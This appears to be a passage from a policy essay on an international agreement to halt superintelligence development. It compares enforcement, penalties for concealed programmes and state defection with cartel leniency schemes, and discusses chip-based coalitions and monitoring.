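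If the United States promised to leave a declared Chinese site alone, the promise would not bind Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' AI, because Russia can't compete. Cartel members who confess have a milder version of this problem, because immunity from the authority's fine doesn't stop customers from suing them for damages. European law limits what these companies have to pay and keeps their confessions out of private lawsuits, so that companies will go on confessing. A state could reduce the danger from other states by declaring its sites to a confidential inspectorate, provided that the inspectorate didn't leak.

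Bias is a further problem. Competition officials don't sell the goods whose prices they investigate, but a government judging a rival's AI programme gains from damaging it, whether or not the rival has broken the rules. It could call an ordinary omission "concealment" and claim the right to impose the heavier penalty. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs it. This reflects who has the power, but it means the two states most likely to be accused would judge each other.

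Intent is also much harder to prove than price-fixing. Price-fixers have to agree with one another, so they leave emails and meeting notes that a confessing company can hand over. No similar record separates a company that hides its pursuit of superintelligence from one that sincerely describes its work as a coding assistant. If a company leaves 10,000 chips off an agreed list, however, inspectors who find them can photograph and count them. It therefore makes sense to apply the heavier penalty for concealment only to hidden facilities, although this requires states to agree on a list first.

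### Declaring openly and racing anyway

If one of these rules works, the states with the most valuable programmes will announce what they are doing and carry on. In the example with a doubled penalty for hidden work, every programme worth more than 60 continues in the open, and these are the programmes a rival most wants to stop.

Reducing penalties for honesty can even encourage the offence. Emons (2020) models companies that choose how much to collude when an authority offers leniency. If they care enough about future profits, leniency doesn't deter them and may lead them to collude more. A great power that plans decades ahead might similarly accept a mild penalty for declared work and continue the work.

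The rival could raise the penalty for declared work until nobody wanted to continue. But in the example, each 1 it adds to that penalty requires adding 2 to the penalty for hidden work, or states will go back to hiding. If the penalty for declared work doubled to 200, the penalty for hidden work would have to exceed 367, so the rival would soon run out of believable threats.

A better response is to separate declaring a project from permission to carry it out. A state would face no penalty for saying that it wanted superintelligence or for listing its data centres, but it would still face the threat if it began a forbidden training run or a recursion. Openness would protect a state only from mistakes and from the heavier penalty for concealment. States that meant to break the rules would still be tempted to hide, so this works only if a large hidden site is expensive to build and fairly likely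 to be discovered.

Scher and colleagues treat open violations separately from secret ones, since methods for detecting cheats are no use against a state that doesn't care who knows. They rely on export controls first, then on sanctions and, in serious cases, on other means of disrupting the project. MIRI's technical governance team argues that not every country would have to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could hold back states outside it. This is plausible for most countries, but it would not work against the United States or China if either walked out, because a coalition it had been leading could not cut it off.

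A state that openly abandoned the agreement would keep its chips, so other states might get only a short warning. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the 10²⁴ limit within hours. Scher and colleagues considered whether to dismantle the world's AI chips and factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips in use under monitoring, partly to preserve the benefits of existing AI.
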